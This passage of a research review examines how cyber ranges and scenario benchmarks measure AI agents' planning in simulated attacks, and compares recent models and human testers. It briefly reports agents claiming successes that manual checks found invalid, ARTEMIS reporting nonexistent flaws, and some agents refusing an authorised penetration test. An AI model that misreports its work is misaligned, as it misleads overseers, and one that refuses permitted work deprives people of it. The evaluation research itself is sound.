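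Deng and colleagues report that differences between five penetration-testing systems shrank by about half when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. This is only limited evidence that stronger models make a system's design less important. The figure is relative to the lowest score, which also rose. On the web tasks, the systems ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the gap narrowed only from 12 percentage points to 9. On the practice machines, the reported narrowing leaves out one specialised system that stayed at four machines while the others reached seven or eight.

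The same researchers argue that stronger models still need help with planning. Their results with GPT-5.2 support this, because the planner improved the model's scores on all three sets of tasks. They also ran several systems with the models' own step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. If this reasoning could replace outside planning, switching it on should have reduced the full system's lead over the best competing system. On the web tasks, that lead stayed at 24 points with GPT-5.2, grew from 27 to 31 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 30 to 25 with Gemini 3 Pro. These leads reflect better tools as well as planning. All three models are also older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the need for an outside planner may have fallen since.

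## How can simulations and scenario tests measure foresight?

A simulated attack can reveal an agent's foresight if testers record what the agent knew before each step, what it expected to happen and what else it could have done. Most published tests record only whether the attack succeeded or how far it got. Some evaluators have designed ways to measure the agent's choices but have published few results.

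### Outcomes and decisions

An outcome measure scores what the attack achieved, such as whether the agent stole a file or how many stages it completed. A decision measure scores whether each step was a good choice given what the agent knew at the time. An agent can score well on one and badly on the other because attacks involve luck. Suppose an agent has one chance to reach a database worth 100 points. From what it has seen, one route has a 70% chance of working and the other 40%. If it takes the second route and gets in, it earns all 100 points on the outcome measure despite making the worse choice.

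The usual name for the cost of a worse choice is regret. If b is the agent's belief about the network,

regret(b, a) = max Q(b, a′) − Q(b, a)

Here Q(b, a) is the expected value of taking action a and choosing well afterwards, and the maximum is over every action a′ the agent could take. In the example, the second route has a regret of 70 − 40 = 30, whether or not it works. Testers rarely know these probabilities for a real network, but they can set them in a simulation.

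Most benchmarks grade outcomes because attacks can take many forms and software can easily check the result, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a review of such tests. But the outcome doesn't show how the agent reached it. *PentestJudge* (2025) warns that an agent could learn to pass by automatically launching every attack it has. That agent might score the same as one that chose a single attack carefully.

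Even the outcome of a test can be hard to establish. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, gave three agent systems 20 tasks involving publicly known weaknesses. They ran each system three times per task with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, for 360 runs. The agents reported 132 successes, but the researchers checked the records by hand and found only 69 valid. In some of the others, the agent had guessed the answer or treated an error message as proof that the attack had worked.

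Partial credit gives more detail. Yu and colleagues defined milestones for each task and measured the fraction that an agent reached. PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 succeeded in 25% of its runs but reached 57% of the milestones on average, which means that many failed runs still made real progress. However, some milestones take longer to reach than others. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full scenario.

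Records of failed runs show more about an agent's decisions. In 56% of the failures that Yu and colleagues studied, the agent drifted from the relevant route, and in 67% it repeated something that had already failed. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) has a category for agents that have the relevant findings but don't combine them into a next step, which almost directly describes poor foresight.

Hindsight can bias such labels, because the graders know the right route and the agent doesn't. Yu and colleagues also counted mistakes that an agent repeated from an earlier run, which appeared in 36% of failures. But the runs were independent, so the agent couldn't remember that an action had failed, and trying it again may have been reasonable.

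Tests should also count poor choices separately from poor execution. *Incalmo*'s developers made this distinction when they examined older agents. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, 47% to 90% of those agents' commands were irrelevant, and the agents carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Better foresight should reduce irrelevant commands more than it reduces execution errors.

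Other measures are easier to collect than to interpret. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, lists the number of routes an agent explores, how often it turns back and how similar its reasoning is from one run to the next. The survey treats frequent turning back as a sign that the agent abandons bad routes in time, but it could equally mean that the agent keeps choosing bad routes. Similar reasoning across runs isn't necessarily good either, since an agent can make the same mistake every time.

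A more direct way to measure foresight is to ask for a forecast and check it. In a pilot study of 50 attack records, Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's estimates of how many steps remained with the true number. The estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, which is a lot when attacks on that kind of network take five to ten steps. But they ranked the routes in roughly the right order (rank correlation 0.71), which is mostly what a planner needs to choose between them. The study didn't test whether GPT-4o could foresee what any particular program would do.

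### What each kind of test can show

| Kind of test | Does real software run? | Usual score | What it can show about decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Yes | Tasks solved | Choices within one puzzle, with the goal already set |
| Abstract network simulators | No | Goals reached and actions used | Each choice, compared with the best one available |
| Cyber ranges | Yes | Steps completed | Choice of route in a long attack, if testers study the records |
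| Scenario tests | Yes | Scenarios completed | Choices at known branching points in a realistic organisation |

NetSecGame and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim are abstract network simulators. An action such as scanning a network is a single move, and the simulator's rules determine the result. Because the rules are known and the networks can be small, researchers can work out the shortest successful attack and compare an agent's choices with it.

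Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, tested language-model agents in both simulators. The thesis compares them with agents trained by reinforcement learning, includes scenarios with and without a defender, and charts how often one type of action follows another. Rigaki also trained a smaller model, Hackphyr, on separate sets of examples for understanding the environment, choosing valid actions and choosing good ones. The same division would be useful in a test, because it would distinguish an agent that misunderstands the situation and attempts something impossible from one that plans badly and chooses a valid but pointless action.

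These simulators are good for studying strategy, but they can't test whether predicting what code does improves planning, because no real program runs in them and the agent has no program behaviour to predict. If a model trained on execution traces did better in CyberBattleSim, the improvement would have to come from some more general skill.

Capture-the-flag tasks have the opposite problem, because they contain real code but few decisions about the wider attack. Live contests add an opponent. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes attack-and-defence contests and four other kinds of test. It reports that models that scored about 70% on security knowledge did much worse in multi-step tests against an adversary.

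Cyber ranges can test long attacks on real software. Many have a planned route, which makes progress easy to count but limits the agent's choices. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has no planted route, according to the institute's December 2026 report. The agent has to work out more for itself, but its progress is harder to score by counting steps.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark of attacks on real software and devices, avoids this problem by placing markers in the environment. On one phone, the testers installed an app whose unique name a web browser should not be able to see. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed one of the phone's protections, whichever route it took.

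### CyScenarioBench

Irregular is a testing lab that works with governments and with AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Its scenario benchmark is the most developed public design for measuring an attacker's decisions. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels of test:

- A task tests one skill, such as writing a piece of code.
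- A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and tests planning and the use of earlier information.
- A campaign is a whole attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty, and also tests how well the model adapts and recovers.

Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents. It studies what the attackers decided and what constrained them, then draws an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It builds a new environment around the tree, with its own layout and obstacles, so that a model can't succeed by remembering a published solution. Some environments have monitoring tools that react to the attacker, or simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled.

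The testers compare each of the model's choices with the tree. They record when the model takes a wrong branch or plans a route that leads to a dead end. They also count impossible state transitions, in which the model assumes a change that could not have happened, such as gaining administrator access from a step that could not have provided it. They also measure how far the model's choices are from the best policy. Regret would be one way to calculate this distance, but Irregular's description gives no formula.

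Impossible transitions are the most relevant of these measures to the claim about code, because they show that the model wrongly predicted what its actions would do. A model that is good at predicting what programs do should make fewer of these errors. It could still take many wrong branches if it misjudges the defenders or pursues the wrong target.

The attack tree can cause errors because it contains only the routes the testers thought of, so a model that finds another route could lose marks for a good decision. The best policy also depends on how much the attacker minds getting caught, which someone has to decide before scoring.

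Irregular acknowledges that its simulations can't fully reproduce real systems, defenders and people. It also says its tools for measuring accumulated errors and tracking the state of the attack are coarse. This seriously limits the benchmark's use for studying foresight. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from rerunning them or checking how Irregular marks a wrong branch.

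The published results also leave out most of what the benchmark was designed to measure. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the scenarios, though it averaged 80% on separate tasks that involved finding and exploiting weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios and averaged 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

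Those are all outcome scores. GPT-5.2-Codex's results show that being good at single tasks isn't enough for a long attack. But Irregular doesn't report how often each model took wrong branches or assumed impossible changes, so the doubling between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could come from better foresight, better technical skill or both. It probably didn't come from better evasion, because the two models scored almost the same on separate evasion tasks (51% and 52%).

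### People and models on the same attack graph

Comparing models with people can help separate choosing a step from carrying it out. In the conference poster *First Person Attacker Simulation in MAL*, Berglund and Ekstedt (2025) propose having people and language models play the same simulated attack, choosing each step from a numbered list. Each choice can reveal new steps, but players can't see what lies further inside the network. Berglund and Ekstedt hypothesize that language models can reason about attack tactics as people do.

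The simulation uses the Meta Attack Language (MAL), which is unrelated to the company Meta. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) explains how MAL works. A designer defines types of asset (such as networks and applications), the attack steps possible on each, and the defences that block those steps. MAL combines these rules with a description of a particular system to produce an attack graph, which contains every sequence of steps that the rules allow.

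This is a good design for studying choices. Every player gets the same options and information, and nobody has to write or run code, so differences in technical skill matter less. The researchers have the whole graph, so they can check whether a better step was available. As in the other abstract simulators, though, the player never has to predict what a program will do. Players may also be able to guess what some steps are for from their names.

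Berglund and Ekstedt are also exploring a mathematical model of an attacker, based on a theory called active inference. It scores each plan π by its expected free energy, where lower is better:

G(π) = −E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)] − E[ln p(o | C)]

The first part measures how much the attacker expects to learn about the hidden state s from the observations o. The second measures how well those observations would fit the attacker's preferences, C. A scan that gains no access can therefore be a good step if the attacker learns a lot from it, though a score based only on progress towards the goal would count it as wasted effort.

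Berglund and Ekstedt do not appear to have published results from the comparison. The closest published experiment is by Sharma, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Large Language and Instance-Based Learning Models in Mimicking Human Cyber-Attack*. They gave 84 students ten minutes to attack a simulated network in which half the machines were decoys, then ran GPT-4o in the same simulator. In the two networks of 40 machines, GPT-4o made as many successful attacks in total as the students, 45 in one and 25 in the other. In the two networks of 500 machines, GPT-4o made 32 and 25, while the students made 29 and 19.

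These matches are weak evidence that GPT-4o chooses as people do. Two attackers can reach the same total by attacking different machines in a different order. The researchers also varied how random GPT-4o's answers were, and the two exact matches came from different settings. Comparing individual steps, as the KTH design does, would be much more informative.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs that human experts and models drew for the same exercises. The models' graphs included 70% to 90% of the key points in the experts' graphs. This shows that the models can map an attack fairly well, but not that they would choose a good route through it.

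### What can distort the results

Models may have seen a test's tasks in training, which usually shows up as a lower score on new tasks of the same kind. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about OpenAI's published figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting software flaws and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder.

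Evaluators deal with this by keeping tasks private or using only flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Irregular also uses current software with no planted flaws. Such a test gets easier as researchers publish the flaws they find, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

Without a defender, a reckless agent can do as well as a careful one. In AISI's ranges, for example, setting off an alert has carried no penalty. One remedy is to run the same scenario with and without a defender, as Rigaki did, and measure how far the agent's score falls.

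Hints in the prompt can reveal steps the agent would otherwise have to choose itself, and can change which model does best. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that on Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best without guidance, while OpenAI's o1-preview did best when the testers split each task into steps. CyberGym defines four levels of help, from the code alone to a full description of the flaw and its repair. Testers measuring foresight should at least report the level of help they gave, and should not tell the agent which step comes next.

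With few runs, a lucky agent can look skilled. Yu and colleagues tested a system using GPT-5.1 that succeeded in 32% of single runs but solved 50% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Success in 9 out of 10 scenarios gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. Decision measures help because each run contains many choices. Distinguishing an agent that chooses well 60% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time would still take nearly 400 choices from each, and more in practice because choices within a run affect one another.

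Changing the scaffold can reverse a comparison between models. In Yu and colleagues' tests, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, the success rate rose from 10% to 32% with the PentestAgent scaffold but fell from 22% to 20% with EnIGMA. Measures of an agent's decisions also depend on the scaffold. With GPT-5.1, the agent drifted from the relevant route in 22% of PentestAgent's failed runs and 88% of EnIGMA's.

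Testers can use the same scaffold for every model or find the best one for each. For FrontierCyber, Irregular reports each model's results with the scaffold that worked best for it, which makes sense for estimating risk. To test the effect of training, testers need to use the same scaffold for every version of the model, ideally one that gives none of them an advantage.

A refusal can look like inability because the agent may stop early or give general advice, as one of the models that Meta compared with CWM sometimes did. To avoid this, Irregular and AISI have tested models with their cyber safeguards turned off. Some models still refuse because of their ordinary training. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that this happened in ExploitGym even though the companies had given the testers special access. Testers therefore also need to read the records and count refusals separately.

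### What a test of the claim would have to report

Evaluators have already published the parts of a test that could show whether predicting code improves attack planning. Such a test would combine them and report:

- **The difference in training.** As in Meta's ablation, the versions of the model would differ only in their training data, but they would need to be strong enough to complete some of the scenarios.
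- **Predictions before each action.** The agent would state what it expected the software to do, and the testers would score this against what happened, as researchers did for the incident-response agent's alerts.
- **The quality of each choice.** This would include Irregular's counts of wrong branches, dead ends and impossible transitions, along with the distance from the best policy.
- **The outcome.** Testers would report the steps completed and the success rate per attempt, after checking every success that the agent reported.
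- **The conditions.** The scaffold, hints, token limit and number of attempts would be the same for every version. Testers would count refusals and run each scenario with and without a defender.

The scenarios would need to be new to the models, contain real software, and include some choices that depend on how that software behaves. Testers could also give one group of agents correct predictions, as an earlier experiment did with ordinary software. If even correct predictions did not improve the agents' choices, training models to predict code better would be unlikely to help them plan.

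The claim would gain support if the version trained on execution predicted more results correctly, made fewer impossible assumptions, chose better steps and got further, and if its advantage was larger when a defender was present. If its predictions improved but its choices did not, better prediction would not have led to better planning. If it chose better individual steps but still picked poor targets or stayed too long, it would have gained tactical foresight without making better strategic decisions.

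## How well do current models carry out simulated attacks, beside earlier models and people?

Leading AI models can now break into a well-secured simulated company network without help, and in the newest test they did so every time. A model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier failed every time. In the best comparison with people, which used older models, one AI agent did better than nine out of ten security professionals on a real university network, though it also reported flaws that did not exist. None of these tests measured how well the models predict what code does, so they can't show whether that ability caused the improvement.

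### A network with no planned way in

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), compares three OpenAI models on it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and included automated security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which contained a weak route for the agent to find, Zero Energy required the agent to find a route that the builders had not planned.

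| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The headlines reported that run, though it took only about a third of the median time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate on this network.

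Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. It may have finished sooner because it chose better actions or because it carried out the same actions faster. The times and costs alone aren't enough to tell which.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of how well they move through a network than of how well they break into one. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in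 the next version.

Other conditions could have made the test easier or harder. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

The difference between the models may be smaller than "always" and "never" suggest. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models can probably do more than the range required.

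### What finding an unplanned route suggests

An agent that knows it is in a test can look for the kinds of weakness that test designers tend to plant, but this is much less useful when nobody has planted any. According to AISI, both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

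Testing a hypothesis usually involves prediction. For example, the attacker described earlier sent a harmless request to find out which configuration a server had. AISI's description is therefore some of the best evidence so far that current models use predictions about software to plan attacks.

This evidence is still indirect, because AISI describes the behaviour without measuring how good the predictions were. An agent can also succeed with poor hypotheses if it can test enough of them. If only one hypothesis in ten is right, an agent that runs 30 independent tests has a 96% chance of finding at least one real weakness. Zero Energy had no defenders to respond to failed tests, and a median run of 15 hours leaves time for many tests. If AISI published how often the models' hypotheses were right, it would be much easier to tell whether they succeeded through good predictions or repeated testing.

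The range also doesn't measure whether a model chose the best route. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves, and one path is enough. All 23 successes were on the same network. If most of the runs relied on the same flaw the builders overlooked, the results show that the models reliably find that flaw, which is less impressive than finding a route through any well-secured network.

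Zero Energy does test one kind of strategic decision, because the model has to choose its own route, though it is given the target and the goal. The test gives the model little reason to think about when to stop, because staying longer in the network carries no risk. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical, and AISI says its results support the rating.

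### Why did the Astra models succeed where GPT-5.6 Sol failed?

A better model of code is one possible reason, but the Astra models have improved in many ways at once. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports leading results in computer use, web browsing, software development, scientific work and cybersecurity. Any of these skills could help an agent that has to build tools and work through an unfamiliar network.

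A result in the announcement suggests a different explanation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it used actions more efficiently than OpenAI's human baseline. A model that quickly learns how a new environment behaves would have an advantage in Zero Energy even if it were no better at predicting what programs do. It would still be using foresight, but that foresight would come from a more general ability than code prediction.

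GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although it was the best of four models at predicting what contest programs do in the October 2026 test described earlier. Being good at that kind of prediction is evidently not enough to solve Zero Energy. That test did not include the Astra models, so it can't show whether they predict programs better than Sol does.

Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that consistency over long tasks may also have been missing. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used systems, but it was weak at organising an attack and avoiding detection. It did worse when a task required it to stay logically consistent for a long time or to decide quickly. Zero Energy had no security team to avoid, but it required many hours of consistent work, so an improvement in consistency alone could have made a large difference.

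Irregular's own comparison shows how broad the improvement was. On FrontierCyber, its benchmark of attacks on real software and devices, Irregular reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, so the labels don't seem to capture what was difficult for that model. GPT-6 Astra gained most on the easy challenges. If better planning were the main cause, the gain might be largest on challenges with more steps, but Irregular's levels may reflect the target's defences more than the length of the attack.

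Testers can't easily switch off a model's ability to predict code without affecting its other abilities. They could make the model reason less, which sharply lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on contest programs. But an agent that reasons less would also get worse at organising its work, reading results and writing tools. If it then succeeded at fewer attacks, testers couldn't tell whether the cause was worse code prediction or one of these other changes.

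### Longer attacks

Models have quickly become able to complete longer attacks on AISI's earlier ranges. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier, simulates an intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a human expert about 14 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the original version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that recent progress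 was not limited to one family of models.

If every step of a 32-step attack is equally reliable and the steps are independent, a model that finishes 30% of attempts must get each step right 96.3% of the time (0.30^(1/32)), and one that finishes 60% must get each step right 98.4% of the time. By this estimate, the later Mythos cut the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%. It could have done so through better foresight or by getting better at noticing and correcting mistakes. Luck could also explain the difference in finished attempts, because each model made only ten, and two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

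Researchers often summarise this kind of progress as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The later Mythos finished a 14-hour scenario slightly more than half the time, so its time horizon for attacks of this kind is very roughly 14 hours. This estimate comes from one scenario, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on it runs from 26% to 88%.

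Zero Energy is newer and harder, but we can't use it to extend this estimate because we have no human time to compare with. The 15.4 hours in AISI's results is how long the model took. Thesis9 points out that the five months people spent on Zero Energy went into building the network, not attacking it, though some news reports compare the fastest run with that figure. AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

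A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean better planning. A 14-hour attack may consist of many short problems, each with an obvious next step, and a model could complete it by reliably solving each one. A shorter attack with a few difficult choices between routes might test foresight more.

### Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's CWM. These models matter for security because their developers can't withdraw them or control how people use them. AISI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber skills. The gap was smaller in a later comparison, which covered progress up to February 2026. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps that came later with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

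NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. In it, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compare Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with other models on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model a known weakness and measures whether the model can turn that weakness into a complete working attack.

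This type of test probably depends a lot on predicting what a program will do with unusual input. But the testers have already chosen the weakness, so the model doesn't have to pick a target and has little of the wider attack to plan. A high score would be evidence that a model understands code well, but not that it makes good strategic decisions. ExploitBench also no longer distinguishes the strongest models, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

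The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested Kimi K3 on whole attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* lists scores for some of the 18 models in the test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 4 |

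Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as Mythos on this scale, but close to several leading companies' models. Mythos was the only model to take over the network without stolen login details. When Booz Allen gave it an employee's login, it gained administrator control on every attempt and worked out its own way of doing so.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 have similar scores on simulated attacks. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at turning known flaws into working attacks, although the models' developers used different settings. If skill at exploiting individual flaws decided how far a model gets in a network, their scores on simulated attacks should differ more. Attacks on company networks often rely instead on passwords and badly configured accounts, and predicting in detail what a program does may help less with those.

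In Meta's tests, CWM solved as many Cybench tasks as Qwen3-Coder, so Qwen3-Coder's score is a useful reference point for CWM. CWM might do better or worse than Qwen3-Coder on a whole network, but matching Qwen3-Coder is a modest result by current standards.

Booz Allen also found that its ranking of models changed when it paired a model with a cheap piece of attack software. On its own, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13.

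Outside researchers can retrain open-weight models, which gives these models one advantage for studying the claim about code. They could run the controlled comparison described earlier on Kimi K3, training it with and without execution traces, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos.

### Agents and professionals on a real network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks. The networks contained about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which required a private connection. The people and agents all started with a student's account. The ten professionals each received $2,000 and could actively work for up to 10 hours over four days.

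The researchers also built a scaffold, ARTEMIS. Its supervisor keeps a task list and notes, assigns work to as many other agents as it needs, and passes their findings to a checker before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

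Each participant's score was the sum, over all of their valid findings, of a severity score and a complexity score. A critical weakness earned 8 points for severity and a merely informational one earned 1. The complexity score was

D + E if the participant exploited the weakness, or D − 0.2E if they only confirmed it

where D is how hard the weakness was to detect and E is how hard it was to exploit. Part of the ranking is below.

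| Rank (of 15) | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
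| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model of that name. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and *Incalmo*'s system got stuck while exploring the network.

The better version of ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its high rank doesn't depend much on how the researchers combined the scores. But the complexity score is a poor measure of how well an attacker plans. Difficult methods score higher, even though a sensible attacker would take an easy way in if there was one.

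People were much more accurate than ARTEMIS. By the paper's figures, 2 of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid (3%), compared with 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS (32%). ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had replied with the standard code for success. The login had failed, and the code meant only that the login page had loaded again. A person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately. This is a mistake about what a program does, and a model that correctly predicted the server's reply to a failed login would probably have avoided it.

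The professionals were also better with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten found a serious weakness in a system that people control through a web page, and both versions of ARTEMIS missed it. But working through text commands helped ARTEMIS with an older server whose page would not load in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on that server, while both versions of ARTEMIS broke in.

ARTEMIS could run up to eight agents in parallel, so it could follow several leads at once. One of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable server that other people later reported, but never went back to it. An agent that has a task list and can delegate to other agents is less likely to lose a lead like this, even without foresight.

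The difference most relevant to strategy is that the best professionals tended to use a weakness they had found to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually submitted it and moved on. In the system that people controlled through a web page, ARTEMIS reported minor problems and missed a much more serious one. This looks like a poor decision about when to stop, but it may be partly due to the scaffold, which passes findings on for submission, and the task, which was to report weaknesses rather than steal anything.

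To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses, Lin, Jones and colleagues chose four that people had found and gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS five levels of hints about each, with two hours per level. It found each of the four at least once, though rarely with the vaguest hints. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a weakness might be, rather than exploiting it. This fits the view that agents struggle more with choosing where to look than with technical skill. However, the agent had only one attempt per level, and the results were erratic. It found one weakness with the most detailed hints, missed it with somewhat less help, and found it again with less help still.

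In the same study, the scaffold made a large difference on a large network. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench's short puzzles, it did almost equally well in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%). Since ARTEMIS helped on the network but barely on the puzzles, it probably helps by organising the work. The researchers did not remove ARTEMIS's parts one at a time, so the gain could come from the task list, the notes, the parallel agents or the longer running time. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent after just under two hours.

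None of these differences is statistically reliable, because the researchers ran each agent once and tested only ten professionals. The winner had also studied the university's public systems before the official start. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so neither the agents nor the professionals had to be as careful as a real intruder.

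The models are also out of date, since all of them came out in 2025 or earlier. The agents' difficulty with graphical interfaces may have largely disappeared, as OpenAI reports leading results in computer use for GPT-6 Astra. The study is still useful for its descriptions of how people and agents choose what to do, but its ranking probably understates how well current agents perform.

### Do AI tools help novices plan an attack?

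RAND, an American research organisation, tested how much leading chatbots from August 2025 improved people's performance on capture-the-flag tasks. The participants were novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity, and they had up to eight hours. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improvement was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder tasks.

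The chatbots may have helped even if a result isn't statistically significant, because small studies can easily miss a real effect. For example, a study would need just over 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%.

By April 2026, the same tasks had become easy for AI agents. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each task in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

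The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these tasks. This is plausible, but no novices took part in the second test. The researchers ran the agents themselves, and a novice might not recognise a stuck process or know what to do about it. A novice attacking a real company would also have to choose a target and decide what to take, whereas a capture-the-flag task specifies both.

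The two tests also differed in both the models and how they were used. The August 2025 models gave advice as chatbots, while the 2026 models ran as agents that could carry out commands. Giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots, or running the August 2025 models as agents, would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

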